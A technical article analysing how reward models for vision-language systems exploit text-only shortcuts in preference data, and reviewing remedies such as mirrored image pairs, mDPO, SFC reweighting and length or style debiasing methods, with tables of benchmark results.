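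5. GPT-5.2 scores every answer again by itself, because its scores in step 3 may depend on the order of the answers. A pair survives only if both rounds favour the same answer.

They trained a reward model on the data from each stage. Overall accuracy pools the pairs of their three benchmarks.

| Training data | Pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–3 | 355,000 | 76.1% |
| Steps 1–4 | 405,000 | 76.9% |
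| Steps 1–5 | 337,000 | 78.7% |
| With reworked text-to-image comparisons | 470,000 | 79.4% |
| With filtered public datasets (the full system) | 929,000 | 80.5% |

The second round of scoring brought the largest gain, 1.8 points, although it removed 68,000 pairs. Every row of the table includes same-model sampling, so the table doesn't show how much that contributes. Measuring its effect would require a comparison with the same questions, labeller and number of pairs, but with the two answers coming from different models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compare their pairs with equally large samples of public datasets, but those samples differ in questions, answering models and labeller all at once.

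Step 4 also relaxes the matching. When it rescues a question with a better answer, a proprietary model wrote the chosen answer and often a weaker model wrote the rejected one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues choose the rescuing model at random to vary the style. Noisy images cause a subtler problem, because a model may answer vaguely or mention the blur, and such phrases would predict rejection. The damage is probably limited. Step 4 added 50,000 pairs, and even if all of them survived step 5 and the text predicted every label, they would raise text-only accuracy on the final 337,000 pairs to only about seven points above chance.

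The criteria may matter more. Besides accuracy and helpfulness, GPT-5.2 grades completeness, language quality, creativity and ethics, much of which a reader can judge without the image. Good language is sound evidence of quality. But under creativity, the judge has to consider whether the details beyond the question are rich and reasonable, which encourages it to prefer the fuller answer, although the instructions also state that a longer answer isn't necessarily better. Training a text-only model on the pairs would help show how these instructions balance out in the labels.

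### Why one model's true and false answers still differ

Two answers drawn from the same distribution are statistically alike before they are labeled. The labels then rank them by how many errors they contain, so any feature of the wording that correlates with errors will also correlate with the label.

The number of claims in an answer is an obvious candidate for a text-only shortcut. If each claim has an independent 20% chance of being false, an answer with five claims will have fewer errors than one with eight in about 70% of the cases that aren't tied. RLAIF-V's length matching doesn't fully prevent this. "There are some objects visible in the background" has as many words as "A clock and two cups stand behind her" but far fewer details that could be wrong. A text-only model could learn to prefer the vaguer sentence, and that rule would fail on data whose annotators wanted detail.

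Layout can also reveal which answer is preferred. Yu, Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work which found that models hallucinate more after a line break, so the answer with more paragraphs would tend to be the worse one. A model may also hedge when it can't see something clearly, or fill the gap with whatever is typical of the scene. These habits correlate with the preference label even when the same model writes both answers.

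*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model from ByteDance, argues that reward models trained on deliberately inserted errors learn the patterns of the editing. ByteDance's developers instead sample several answers to a prompt and compare them with the known solution. They rank correct, well-formatted answers first, wrong but well-formatted ones second, and wrong, badly formatted ones last. A text-only model can detect bad formatting, which is a valid reason to rank an answer lower, but formatting doesn't help it tell correct answers from wrong ones that are also well formatted.

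*ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a safety dataset with 53,101 queries, takes the opposite approach and collects one answer from each of nine models so that no single style dominates. This prevents one model from writing all the rejected answers, but a text-only model can still learn which of the nine tends to win, as it can with VLFeedback's pool of twelve.

### Two images that reverse the label

Changing the image gives a stronger guarantee that text alone cannot separate the answers. For example, the question "What colour is the sofa?" can appear twice with the answers "The sofa is red" and "The sofa is blue", once with a photograph of a red sofa and once with a photograph of a blue one. The chosen answer is "The sofa is red" for the first photograph and "The sofa is blue" for the second.

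A text-only scorer computes the same s(q, a) and s(q, b) for both photographs, so it ranks the same answer higher each time. If that answer is a, the scorer is right about the red sofa and wrong about the blue one, and if it is b, the reverse is true. Barring ties, every text-only scorer therefore gets exactly 50% on a dataset made up entirely of such mirrored pairs.

The proof holds no matter which features of the text the scorer uses, including length, stock phrases, authorship and patterns that nobody has noticed. It also covers a judge that chooses at random. A judge that can't see the photographs picks answer a with the same probability p for both, so it expects to get p + (1 − p) = 1 of the two pairs right. The only precaution is to present the answers in the same order for both photographs or in random order, since otherwise a judge that favours the first answer could score higher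 because of the order.

Mirrored pairs also change what training rewards. Let m be the lead that the image gives the correct answer, and t the lead that the text gives to a. The total loss on the two pairs is

−log σ(m + t) − log σ(m − t)

For any value of m, this total loss is lowest when t is zero. With an image lead of one point, it is 0.63 if the text adds nothing and 1.36 if the text adds two points in favour of a. Training on mirrored pairs therefore pushes t toward zero, whereas on ordinary pairs a text rule lowers the loss and leaves less of it for the image to reduce.

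Mistakes in the images don't change a text-only scorer's 50% accuracy. Suppose an edit is meant to turn a red sofa blue, but the sofa stays red in a tenth of cases. The dataset still marks opposite answers as correct, so a text-only scorer still gets one of the two pairs right. A scorer that read the images perfectly would get one pair wrong in each failed case, which would limit its accuracy to 95%.

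Zhang, Zhao and colleagues have already trained on pairs with this property, though for a different purpose. Text-to-image datasets record which of two generated pictures people preferred for a prompt. DT2IT-MRM turns each record into a preference pair about both pictures, with the answers "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the reverse. The order of the pictures is random, so the wording carries no information about the label. A reward model trained only on 50,000 of these pairs reached 63.1% overall accuracy, compared with 77.5% for 50,000 of the ordinary DT2IT-MRM pairs. Mirrored text is evidently not enough to make good training data. A model can learn to decide which generated picture is better without becoming much better at checking what an answer claims about a photograph.

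### One answer, two images

The DPO method of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, mDPO, needs only one answer and a damaged copy of the image. Since Bunny had learned about as much from preference pairs without the images, they added a comparison in which the image is the only thing that varies. With r for DPO's implicit reward and v⁻ for the damaged image, the new loss is

−log σ( r(v, q, a⁺) − r(v⁻, q, a⁺) )

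The model should assign the chosen answer a higher probability with the intact image than with the damaged one. Any part of r that depends only on the question and the answer is the same for both images, so it cancels. A text-only rule therefore leaves this loss at 0.69, the value for a 50/50 guess, however well it predicts the original labels.

The full objective adds this to the ordinary DPO loss, together with a third term, the anchor:

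−log σ( r(v, q, a⁺) − δ )

DPO can widen the gap between two answers while making both less probable. With δ set to zero, the anchor pushes the chosen answer's probability above what it was before training.

On MMHalBench, Bunny scored 2.28 after ordinary DPO and 2.96 after mDPO, and its hallucination rate fell from 56% to 42%. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved less, from 2.14 to 2.39. Experts who compared the two versions of Bunny preferred the one trained with ordinary DPO on only 11% of the questions. Wang and colleagues also tested Bunny with each new term left out:

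| | Without the anchor | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Without the image comparison | 2.28 | 2.36 |
| With the image comparison | 2.50 | 2.96 |

The anchor alone adds 0.08 and the image comparison alone adds 0.22, but together they add 0.68, more than twice the sum. The image comparison has the larger effect on its own, and Wang and colleagues call it the crucial part, but two thirds of the combined improvement also depends on the anchor. The table gives one score for each combination, so some of this interaction may be due to chance.

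About half of the gain over ordinary DPO comes from one of the benchmark's eight question types, questions that assume something false about the image. Bunny's score on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Following the text misleads a model on such questions, so the improvement fits the method's purpose. But on questions about attributes, mDPO scored 3.08, slightly below ordinary DPO (3.25) and well below the untrained model (3.92).

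Bunny also mentioned fewer of the objects in AMBER's images after mDPO than after DPO (67.4% versus 74.1%). The share of its descriptions with hallucinations was 37.7% after mDPO, down from 58.9% after DPO, but some of that reduction may come from mentioning fewer objects.

### How damaged the image should be

Wang and colleagues make the damaged image by "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image", which could mean that they keep less than 20% or remove less than 20%. Removing a thin strip would usually leave the answer true, so the model would have to prefer one adequate image to another. The rest of the paper suggests that they keep the small part, since it describes the cropped image as containing too little visual information and rejects a milder alteration because it may not make the image clearly worse.

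The table compares four ways of choosing the worse image. Its last column gives the share of Bunny's descriptions on Object HalBench that mention objects that are not in the image.

| Worse image | MMHalBench score | Descriptions with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Crop of 0–20% | 2.96 | 27.0% |
| Crop of 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7% |
| Mild alterations, as in the MoCo v2 training method | 2.82 | 32.3% |
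| A random other image | 2.81 | 40.7% |
| No image comparison | 2.36 | 40.3% |

Using a random image helps with MMHalBench's questions but not at all with the descriptions. Wang and colleagues explain that random images are too easy to reject because the model only has to notice that the topic is wrong. The caption experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues, where the rejected caption belonged to another image, had a similar weakness.

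Crops bring a new risk, because the model can recognise a crop without reading the answer. A reward model could, for example, add three points to the score whenever the image is complete. The bonus would give a low loss on the image comparison but would not help with the model's real task of ranking answers about the same photograph, since they would all receive it. This is an image-only shortcut, the counterpart of the text-only one.

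DPO offers some protection against this shortcut. A policy's probabilities for all possible answers must add up to one, so it can't make every answer more probable when the image is intact. It can still favour answers that sound like the training data when the image is intact and other answers when it is damaged. Recognising damage doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, since random images are complete and still raised the MMHalBench score from 2.36 to 2.81. A direct check would pair a false answer with both the intact and the cropped image. If the model still scores the answer higher with the intact image, by the same margin as for a correct answer, it has learned to detect crops.

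*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses the same problem in reward models for generated pictures. These models usually train on pairs with one prompt and two pictures, where the label reflects both how good a picture looks and how well it matches the prompt. A model can often choose the more attractive picture without reading the prompt, and the paper argues that larger datasets may even strengthen this reliance on style. Its remedy, CrossPairs, adds pairs with one picture and two descriptions, one correct and one incorrect. Because both descriptions share the same picture, a model can't choose between them by how the picture looks. However, if the incorrect descriptions sound less plausible, as with the purple dogs in *HNC*, it can choose the correct one from the text alone.

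### Using both images and both answers

To block shortcuts on both sides, each image has to be right for one answer and wrong for the other. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) builds this into a training loss. It takes two images that differ in a detail, with a matching answer for each. The loss rewards the model for connecting the first answer with the first image and rejecting the second image, then does the same with the roles exchanged:

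L = L(image 1, answer 1, image 2) + L(image 2, answer 2, image 1)

The paper includes the second half because, if one image always loses, a model can learn to reject it by superficial features such as its visual style. With both halves, a bonus for one image or one answer helps in one term and hurts in the other.

*Learning More from Less* (2026) applies counterfactual images to charts in a method called ChartCF. Each example has an original chart, an altered chart, and the correct answer to the same question for each. One loss trains the model to prefer the original answer to the altered one when it sees the original chart. Another trains it to make the original answer more probable with the original chart than with the altered one. Both losses always favor the original answer or chart over the altered one. If altered values differed in some regular way, such as being rounder, a text-only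 rule could therefore still reduce the first loss. Adding the reverse case, in which the model sees the altered chart and should prefer the altered answer, would remove this shortcut. This would need no new data, since each example already contains both charts and both answers.

The symmetrical design still allows a shortcut if both the images and the answers show where they came from. Suppose that editing the sofa leaves slightly blurred edges, and that a model wrote the answers for edited images in a recognisable style. A reward model could learn to match the blurred image with the model-written answer and the clean image with the other one. It would get every mirrored pair right without checking the sofa's colour. The 50% proof still holds because this rule needs the image, but the rule uses the image only to detect editing.

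Developers can make this harder by having one model write both answers under the same instructions and by processing both images the same way. Charts are convenient because a program can draw each version from different numbers. Goyal and colleagues avoided editing by pairing two real photographs with the same question, though finding a suitable second photograph takes human work.

### A reward for consistent verdicts

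For judges that write out their reasoning, the training reward can also include the comparison. Kumar and colleagues trained MJ1, the judge that describes the image before checking each answer's claims, on the sum of three rewards: up to 0.2 for the right format, 1 for the correct verdict and 1 for consistency. They call the consistency reward counterfactual, but it involves changing only the order of the answers.

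To test consistency, they swap the two answers in the input and exchange their names in the judge's description, claims and checks. They then delete the final evaluation and the scores and have the judge write these again. The reward is 1 if the judge now prefers the answer in the other position. Before they added this reward, the judge picked the answer named A about twice as often as the one named B, although the correct verdicts were balanced. Afterwards, it picked the two nearly equally often.

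This removes position bias, but a judge could earn the reward without looking at the image. A judge that always preferred the longer answer, for example, would pick the same answer in either order. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the reward gives no further reason to use the image on pairs that text can separate. They also acknowledge that a judge might write descriptions that agree with its verdict but have nothing to do with the image. They think this would be difficult but can't rule it out.

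MJ1 scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 58.5% for its base model and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The written checks account for a little of the gain over the base model, since prompting that model to use them improved accuracy by 1.7 points on reasoning questions and 3.8 on edited images. Kumar and colleagues don't report a training run without the consistency reward, so how much it contributed is unknown. Their training data also included 20,000 RLAIF-V pairs, in which the same model wrote both answers.

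A stricter version would replace the image with one that reverses the correct verdict, and give the reward only if the judge changes its verdict. As with mirrored pairs, a text-only judge would give the same verdict both times, so it would never receive the reward. The judge would have to get some of these cases right on its own before it could learn from them. The similar reward for audio models failed for this reason.

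### Can careful annotation remove the shortcuts?

Li and colleagues consider it impractical to remove text-only shortcuts during annotation, since people can't see all of them. They prefer to correct for the shortcuts during training, with a method that works on any preference dataset.

Their argument applies to attempts to clean up the wording. RLAIF-V's pairs match in author and average length but can still differ in the number of claims, and correcting that would leave another pattern to fix. In *HNC*, Dönmez and colleagues took each false detail from elsewhere in the same scene and drew replacements with the frequencies found in the true captions, but unusual numbers of objects still made some false captions identifiable from the text alone.

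The argument does not apply to mirrored pairs, because they work without anyone knowing what the shortcuts are. Their use is limited by the supply of images and the kind of question. It is easy to say what picture would make "The sofa is blue" true, but if an annotator prefers one of two accurate descriptions because it is clearer, no change to the sofa will reverse that preference. Training only on mirrored pairs would also not teach a reward model to mark down garbled answers, since those answers would have to win half the time. Developers will therefore want to mix mirrored pairs with ordinary ones.

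Adding mirrored pairs to a dataset can lower the overall text-only accuracy without making the ordinary pairs any less predictable from text. If text predicts 85% of the ordinary labels and 50% of the mirrored ones, an equal mix of the two gives 67.5%. If the mirrored pairs are all short questions about colours and the ordinary pairs are all long descriptions, a model could learn to use the image for the short questions and keep using its text rule for the long descriptions. The mirrored pairs have to resemble the ordinary ones in topic, length and phrasing for the model to learn to use the image on both.

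## Training methods that discount text-only predictions

Mirrored pairs need two images for every question, but most existing preference pairs come with only one. Li and colleagues therefore keep the biased pairs but give less weight to those whose labels a text-only model predicts easily, and more to those whose labels become predictable only with the image. Developers of text reward models have tried related corrections, usually for a specific feature such as length. The results of RoVRM, a multimodal reward model, seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' approach, because adding preference pairs without images improved the model.

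### Two copies of one reward model

The algorithm trains two reward models side by side:

1. Both copies start from InternVL2-8B with the same weights and train on the same pairs. One copy receives the images and the other doesn't.
2. Each copy scores the two answers in a pair. This gives two Bradley-Terry losses, L_full for the copy with images and L_text for the text-only copy.
3. The shortcut-failure coefficient (SFC) is the text-only copy's share of the combined loss: SFC = L_text / (L_full + L_text).
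4. The copy with images trains on SFC · L_full instead of L_full. The text-only copy trains on its ordinary loss.
5. After training, the developers discard the text-only copy. The other copy then works exactly like a standard reward model and costs no more to run, although training costs more because two models have to process every pair.

The table applies the weight to three invented pairs. The last two columns give each pair's share of the total push on the score gaps, as if these pairs were the whole dataset. The push from one pair is 1 − σ(Δ), as in the earlier discussion of the training signal, and reweighting multiplies it by SFC.

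| Pair | L_full | L_text | SFC | Share of the push, standard training | Share of the push, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image reveals the label and the text misleads | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 18% | 31% |
| The text reveals the label | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 18% | 7% |
| The label is wrong | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 64% | 62% |

In standard training, the first two pairs count equally, because the copy with images does equally well on both. Reweighting makes the first count more than four times as much as the second. The mislabelled pair keeps about the same share, since neither copy can predict a wrong label. If the weight were L_text alone, this pair's share would rise to 74%. Including L_full in the formula keeps the method from giving labelling errors much more influence, though it doesn't reduce their influence much either.

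Li and colleagues treat SFC as a fixed number when they compute the gradient. Otherwise the gradient for the copy with images would also include the effect of that copy's loss on SFC. The derivative of L_full · L_text / (L_full + L_text) with respect to L_full is SFC², so the three effective weights would become 0.73, 0.04 and 0.25, and the first pair would count 18 times as much as the second.

The method has an effect only if the two copies make different predictions. If the copy with images learned the same text rule at the same pace, L_full would equal L_text on every pair, and every weight would be one half, even for pairs that the rule gets wrong. Once the image starts to help on some pairs, those pairs gain weight, which tends to increase the model's use of images. A model that makes good use of images from the start might therefore benefit more from the method.

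Li and colleagues also go through the data only once, so both losses on a pair come from models that haven't yet trained on it. In a second pass, the text-only copy might have memorized some labels, and a low L_text would no longer mean that the wording predicts the label.

### What the weight measures

Li and colleagues also interpret SFC in terms of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For a label with two possible values, entropy is 0 if the label is certain and 0.69 if both values are equally likely, which is also the loss for a 50/50 guess. Let H(y | t) be the average uncertainty about the label y given the text t, and H(y | t, v) the average uncertainty given both the text and the image v.

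A model's average loss can't fall below the corresponding entropy, and it reaches that minimum only if the model has learned the true probabilities. The derivation assumes that both copies come close to it, so that the losses can stand in for the entropies:

SFC ≈ H(y | t) / ( H(y | t) + H(y | t, v) )

Now let ρ be the share of the uncertainty left by the text that the image removes:

ρ = ( H(y | t) − H(y | t, v) ) / H(y | t)

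Then H(y | t, v) = (1 − ρ) · H(y | t). Substituting this and cancelling H(y | t) gives

SFC ≈ 1 / (1 + 1 − ρ) = 1 / (2 − ρ)

The weight is 0.5 if the image adds nothing, 0.67 if it removes half of the remaining uncertainty, and 1 if it settles the label.

The formula explains why the weights go in the right direction, but it describes averages, and the algorithm weights each pair separately. The second pair in the table has a weight of 0.20, which the formula can't produce because seeing an image can't increase average uncertainty. The assumption is also doubtful in the cases that matter most, where the copy that receives the images ignores them. Its loss is then higher than H(y | t, v), so the weight understates how much the image could contribute.

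Reweighting makes the text less predictive of the labels. Suppose a text rule gets 85 of 100 pairs right, and the text-only copy always gives the rule's choice a probability of 85%. L_text is then 0.16 on the 85 pairs and 1.90 on the other 15. If L_full is 0.2 for every pair, the weights are 0.45 and 0.90, and the rule is right in 74% of the weighted data, down from 85%. Weighting each pair by 1 divided by the probability that the text-only copy gave to the correct label would lower this to 50%. SFC corrects less, so it leaves part of the shortcut in place but also keeps some of the sound text evidence.

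Li and colleagues compare their method, SFC, with group distributionally robust optimization, which focuses training on whichever group of examples the model handles worst. That approach requires someone to divide the examples into groups, whereas SFC treats each pair as its own group. They hypothesize that the worst-handled pairs will tend to be those that can't be predicted from text alone.

### Accuracy after reweighting

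With reweighting, average accuracy in the six cross-dataset tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while average same-dataset accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gap shrank by half, from 23.2 to 11.7 points. A model that relies less on the shortcut would be expected to lose some same-dataset accuracy. Shortcut-failure degradation (SFD) also fell in all six cross-dataset tests, which supports the explanation that the models relied less on the text.

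Cross-dataset accuracy improved by 6.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 6.8 for the 4-billion model and 10.4 for the 8-billion model. Larger models might gain more because they use images better and so get more informative weights, but three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend.

Li and colleagues then repeated the best-of-64 tests with the reweighted models. The figures in brackets are the changes from the standard reward model trained on the same data.

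| Reward model's training data | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 (+1.2) | 84.7 (+4.2) | 3.74 (+0.04) |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 (+0.6) | 73.8 (+4.2) | 3.71 (+0.28) |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 (+4.6) | 79.6 (+6.5) | 3.61 (+0.06) |

All nine scores improved. The two scores that standard reward models had clearly lowered, LLaVA-Bench for POVID and MM-Vet for RLHF-V, were slightly higher than with no selection. The nine results are not independent, because they come from only three reward models and three sets of questions.

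The gains are less clear evidence that the models use the images more. For VLFeedback and RLHF-V, the hallucination score on MMHal-V barely moved, while the LLaVA-Bench score, which reflects helpfulness, rose by 4.2 and 6.5 points. If the models had mainly become better at checking answers against the image, the hallucination score should have improved more. They may instead have unlearned a narrow rule about wording and so stopped rejecting helpful answers. GPT-4o's preference for informative answers could also have raised the LLaVA-Bench scores. For POVID, however, the MMHal-V score clearly improved.

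Li and colleagues estimated the results for fewer than 64 candidates by averaging GPT-4o's grade for the answer the reward model scored highest over every possible subset of N answers. With a larger N, there are better answers to choose from, but also more chances that one scores well because of an error in the reward model. They report that the reweighted models made better use of additional candidates and were less prone to this problem.

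### Where reweighting may fail

SFC discounts both sound text evidence and shortcuts because it can't distinguish between them. If one of two answers is garbled, the text-only copy will quickly learn to reject it, and such pairs will get less weight even though the label is correct for any image. The reward model may still learn to reject garbled answers, since the weight doesn't drop to zero and garbled text is easy to recognise. The best-of-64 tests would hardly reveal a weakness here, because a competent model like InternVL2-8B seldom writes garbled answers. A test set in which the wording alone justifies the label would show how much of the ability to use sound text evidence the reward model loses.

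On POVID, SFC may have few pairs to emphasise. If the text-only copy had the standard text-only model's error rate of 0.5%, it would fail on only about 80 of the 16,336 training pairs. The real number is higher because the copy makes more mistakes before it has learned the rule. When both copies get a pair right with near certainty, the weights mean little. For example, losses of 0.001 and 0.002 give a weight of 0.33 or 0.67, depending on which copy has the lower loss, although both have essentially solved the pair. The POVID results in the table show that SFC can still help, but it can't add visual comparisons that the dataset lacks.

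Li and colleagues tested only three datasets and one family of models, and compared their method only with standard training. A useful control would give both copies of the model the images and train them with different random seeds. If that also improved transfer, part of the benefit would come from emphasising pairs that a second model finds difficult, whether or not text is the reason. The code is public, but no independent group appears to have published a replication.

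The same procedure could target other shortcuts. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the text-only copy with one that receives only the image, or only its background, and giving more weight to the pairs on which that copy fails. They do not test this adaptation.

### Methods for text reward models

Researchers who work on text reward models can't remove an image to expose a shortcut, so they usually begin by naming a feature that the reward should ignore. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, addressed length by giving a reward model two scoring layers, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two scores has to rank the chosen answer higher. A further term pushes the length score to correlate with the number of tokens in an answer and the quality score not to:

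|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

Another term keeps the weights of the two layers orthogonal so that they use different aspects of the model's internal state. The developers drop the length layer before reinforcement learning, much as Li and colleagues drop their text-only copy.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained this model on 22,065 text-only pairs. The correlation between its quality score and length was just −0.03, and its accuracy on test pairs was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for a standard model. But splitting the test pairs by length shows that it still made many of the same mistakes:

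| Test pairs | Standard model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Rejected answer is longer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

If both kinds of pair were equally common, accuracy would rise by less than one point, from about 63% to 64%. ODIN therefore removed the correlation without becoming much better at judging quality, and it was still wrong more than half the time when the rejected answer was longer. This may be because training reduces the correlation across answers to different prompts, while each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. ODIN's reward was still more useful in reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred answers from policies trained with it to answers of similar length from policies trained with a standard reward and a length penalty.

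Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, extended the idea to several features at once with a method called PRISM. Programs measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The loss is

−log σ(Δ − λ₁K) + λ₂R

K is higher when the two answers have similar features, so the model has to separate such answers by a wider margin. This effect is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. When both answers have the same score, it raises the size of the gradient on the score difference from 0.50 to at most 0.52. The penalty R, which adds up the squared correlations between the reward and each feature, probably has a larger effect. The features include GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness, which is questionable because a good reward should correlate with those ratings.

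PRISM averaged 71.0% on RM-Bench, a benchmark for text reward models, compared with 70.1% for the next-best model. The scores it gave answers had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet it was right on 90.6% of the easy comparisons, where style favours the better answer, and only 46.9% of the hard ones, where style favours the worse answer. As with ODIN, removing the overall correlation didn't stop style from misleading the model in individual comparisons.

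BiasReducer works on reward models that have already finished training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the final scoring layer, whose weights w turn the model's internal state into a score. For a feature such as length or confidence, they estimate the direction C in which the internal state varies with that feature. They then subtract part of w along C:

w′ = w − λ · (w · C) / (C · C) · C

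With λ = 1, the new weights have no component in that direction. Liu and colleagues choose λ separately for each feature, using labelled pairs to limit the loss of accuracy. For a new dataset, they use the answers and their original scores to choose which edits to apply, without needing labels.

Across five text reward models, the version that combines several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, from 52.5% to 60.8%, and by 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of judging biases. The largest gain was 18.0 points, on user votes selected because style conflicts with the preferred answer, but this only raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the level of guessing. In reinforcement learning with Qwen3-4B, training with an edited reward model led to answers averaging 285 words, compared with 331 for the original, and a separate judge rated their quality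 slightly higher.

Tests that include only cases where style misleads can exaggerate the benefit of removing a feature, because removing it may lower accuracy where style and quality agree. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) calls such trade-offs a common issue for debiasing methods, though its own method largely avoided them on one text benchmark. Li and colleagues made the same kind of trade-off when they gave up 1.2 points of same-dataset accuracy.

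The papers on ODIN, PRISM and BiasReducer include no tests with images. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) trains the reward on internal variables meant to be free of the bias, and its experiments also used only synthetic and text data. Developers could in principle apply such methods to a multimodal reward model's scoring layer. But correcting for length alone would probably do little for POVID, VLFeedback or RLHF-V, since text-only models remained accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths. Longer lists of features would help only if they included the relevant patterns. Methods that target named features have an advantage over SFC because they needn't discount text evidence outside the list, such as whether an answer makes sense.

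### Why adding text-only pairs can also help

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *RoVRM*, start from the idea that much of what people value in an answer is the same with or without an image. They turn LLaVA-1.5-7B into a reward model in three phases:

1. It trains on 20,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a text-only dataset.
2. It trains on 10,000 pairs about images, with a caption in place of each image.
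3. It trains on RLAIF-V pairs with the images themselves.

The first two phases use pairs selected because they affect the model's weights much as the next phase's data does. The table shows results when each reward model chose among eight answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. AMBER measures how many image descriptions contain hallucinations and how many of the pictured objects the descriptions mention.

| Reward model | LLaVA-Bench score | AMBER descriptions with hallucinations | AMBER objects mentioned |
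|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 66.7 | 37.1% | 50.3% |
| Trained only on pairs with images | 73.6 | 29.0% | 50.8% |
| RoVRM without the UltraFeedback phase | 71.3 | 26.7% | 51.0% |
| RoVRM | 82.0 | 23.9% | 53.2% |

Leaving out UltraFeedback lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 10.7 points but raised the hallucination rate by only 2.8 points, so in this test the text pairs mainly improved the choice of helpful answers. They mattered more for hallucinations in reinforcement learning, where the rate was 23.4% with the full method and 35.0% without the UltraFeedback phase. The answers RoVRM selected also mentioned more of the objects in the images, so more cautious descriptions don't fully explain the lower hallucination rate.

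A reward model trained without any image pairs did worse, particularly in reinforcement learning. But a model trained on text and then on 5,000 image pairs matched one trained on all 83,000 image pairs without the text phase.

These results, and the similar one that Zhang, Yang and colleagues reported, are compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues because text plays different roles in the two kinds of data. UltraFeedback questions have no images, so the text contains everything the annotator needed to judge the answers. Rules such as "answer the question" and "don't contradict yourself" work there, and they still work when the question is about a photograph. In POVID, by contrast, the wording predicts the label only because of how GPT-4V inserted the errors. RoVRM's first phase teaches the general rules, while reweighting reduces the influence of wording cues like those in POVID.

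Text pairs from another source may also weaken a shortcut directly. There is no reason to expect POVID's link between unrequested detail and rejection to appear in UltraFeedback, so the link would be less reliable for a model trained on both. But text data has its own biases. The chosen answer was longer in 66% of the text pairs on which Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested ODIN, and a model could carry a preference for length over to answers about images.

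RoVRM's image pairs came from RLAIF-V, whose matched answers probably contain a weaker shortcut than POVID's, so its results don't show that text pairs can overcome a strong shortcut. Wang, Gan and colleagues also don't report text-only accuracy or SFD for their reward models.

The two methods could work together. If a pair has no image, both model copies in Li and colleagues' method receive the same input, so their losses should be similar and SFC should stay near one half. Adding text pairs could therefore preserve a reward model's ability to recognise badly written or irrelevant answers, while reweighting discounts text-only predictions on the image pairs. Testing this would require training on POVID with each method alone and with both, then measuring accuracy across datasets and on pairs where the better answer can legitimately be chosen from the text alone.
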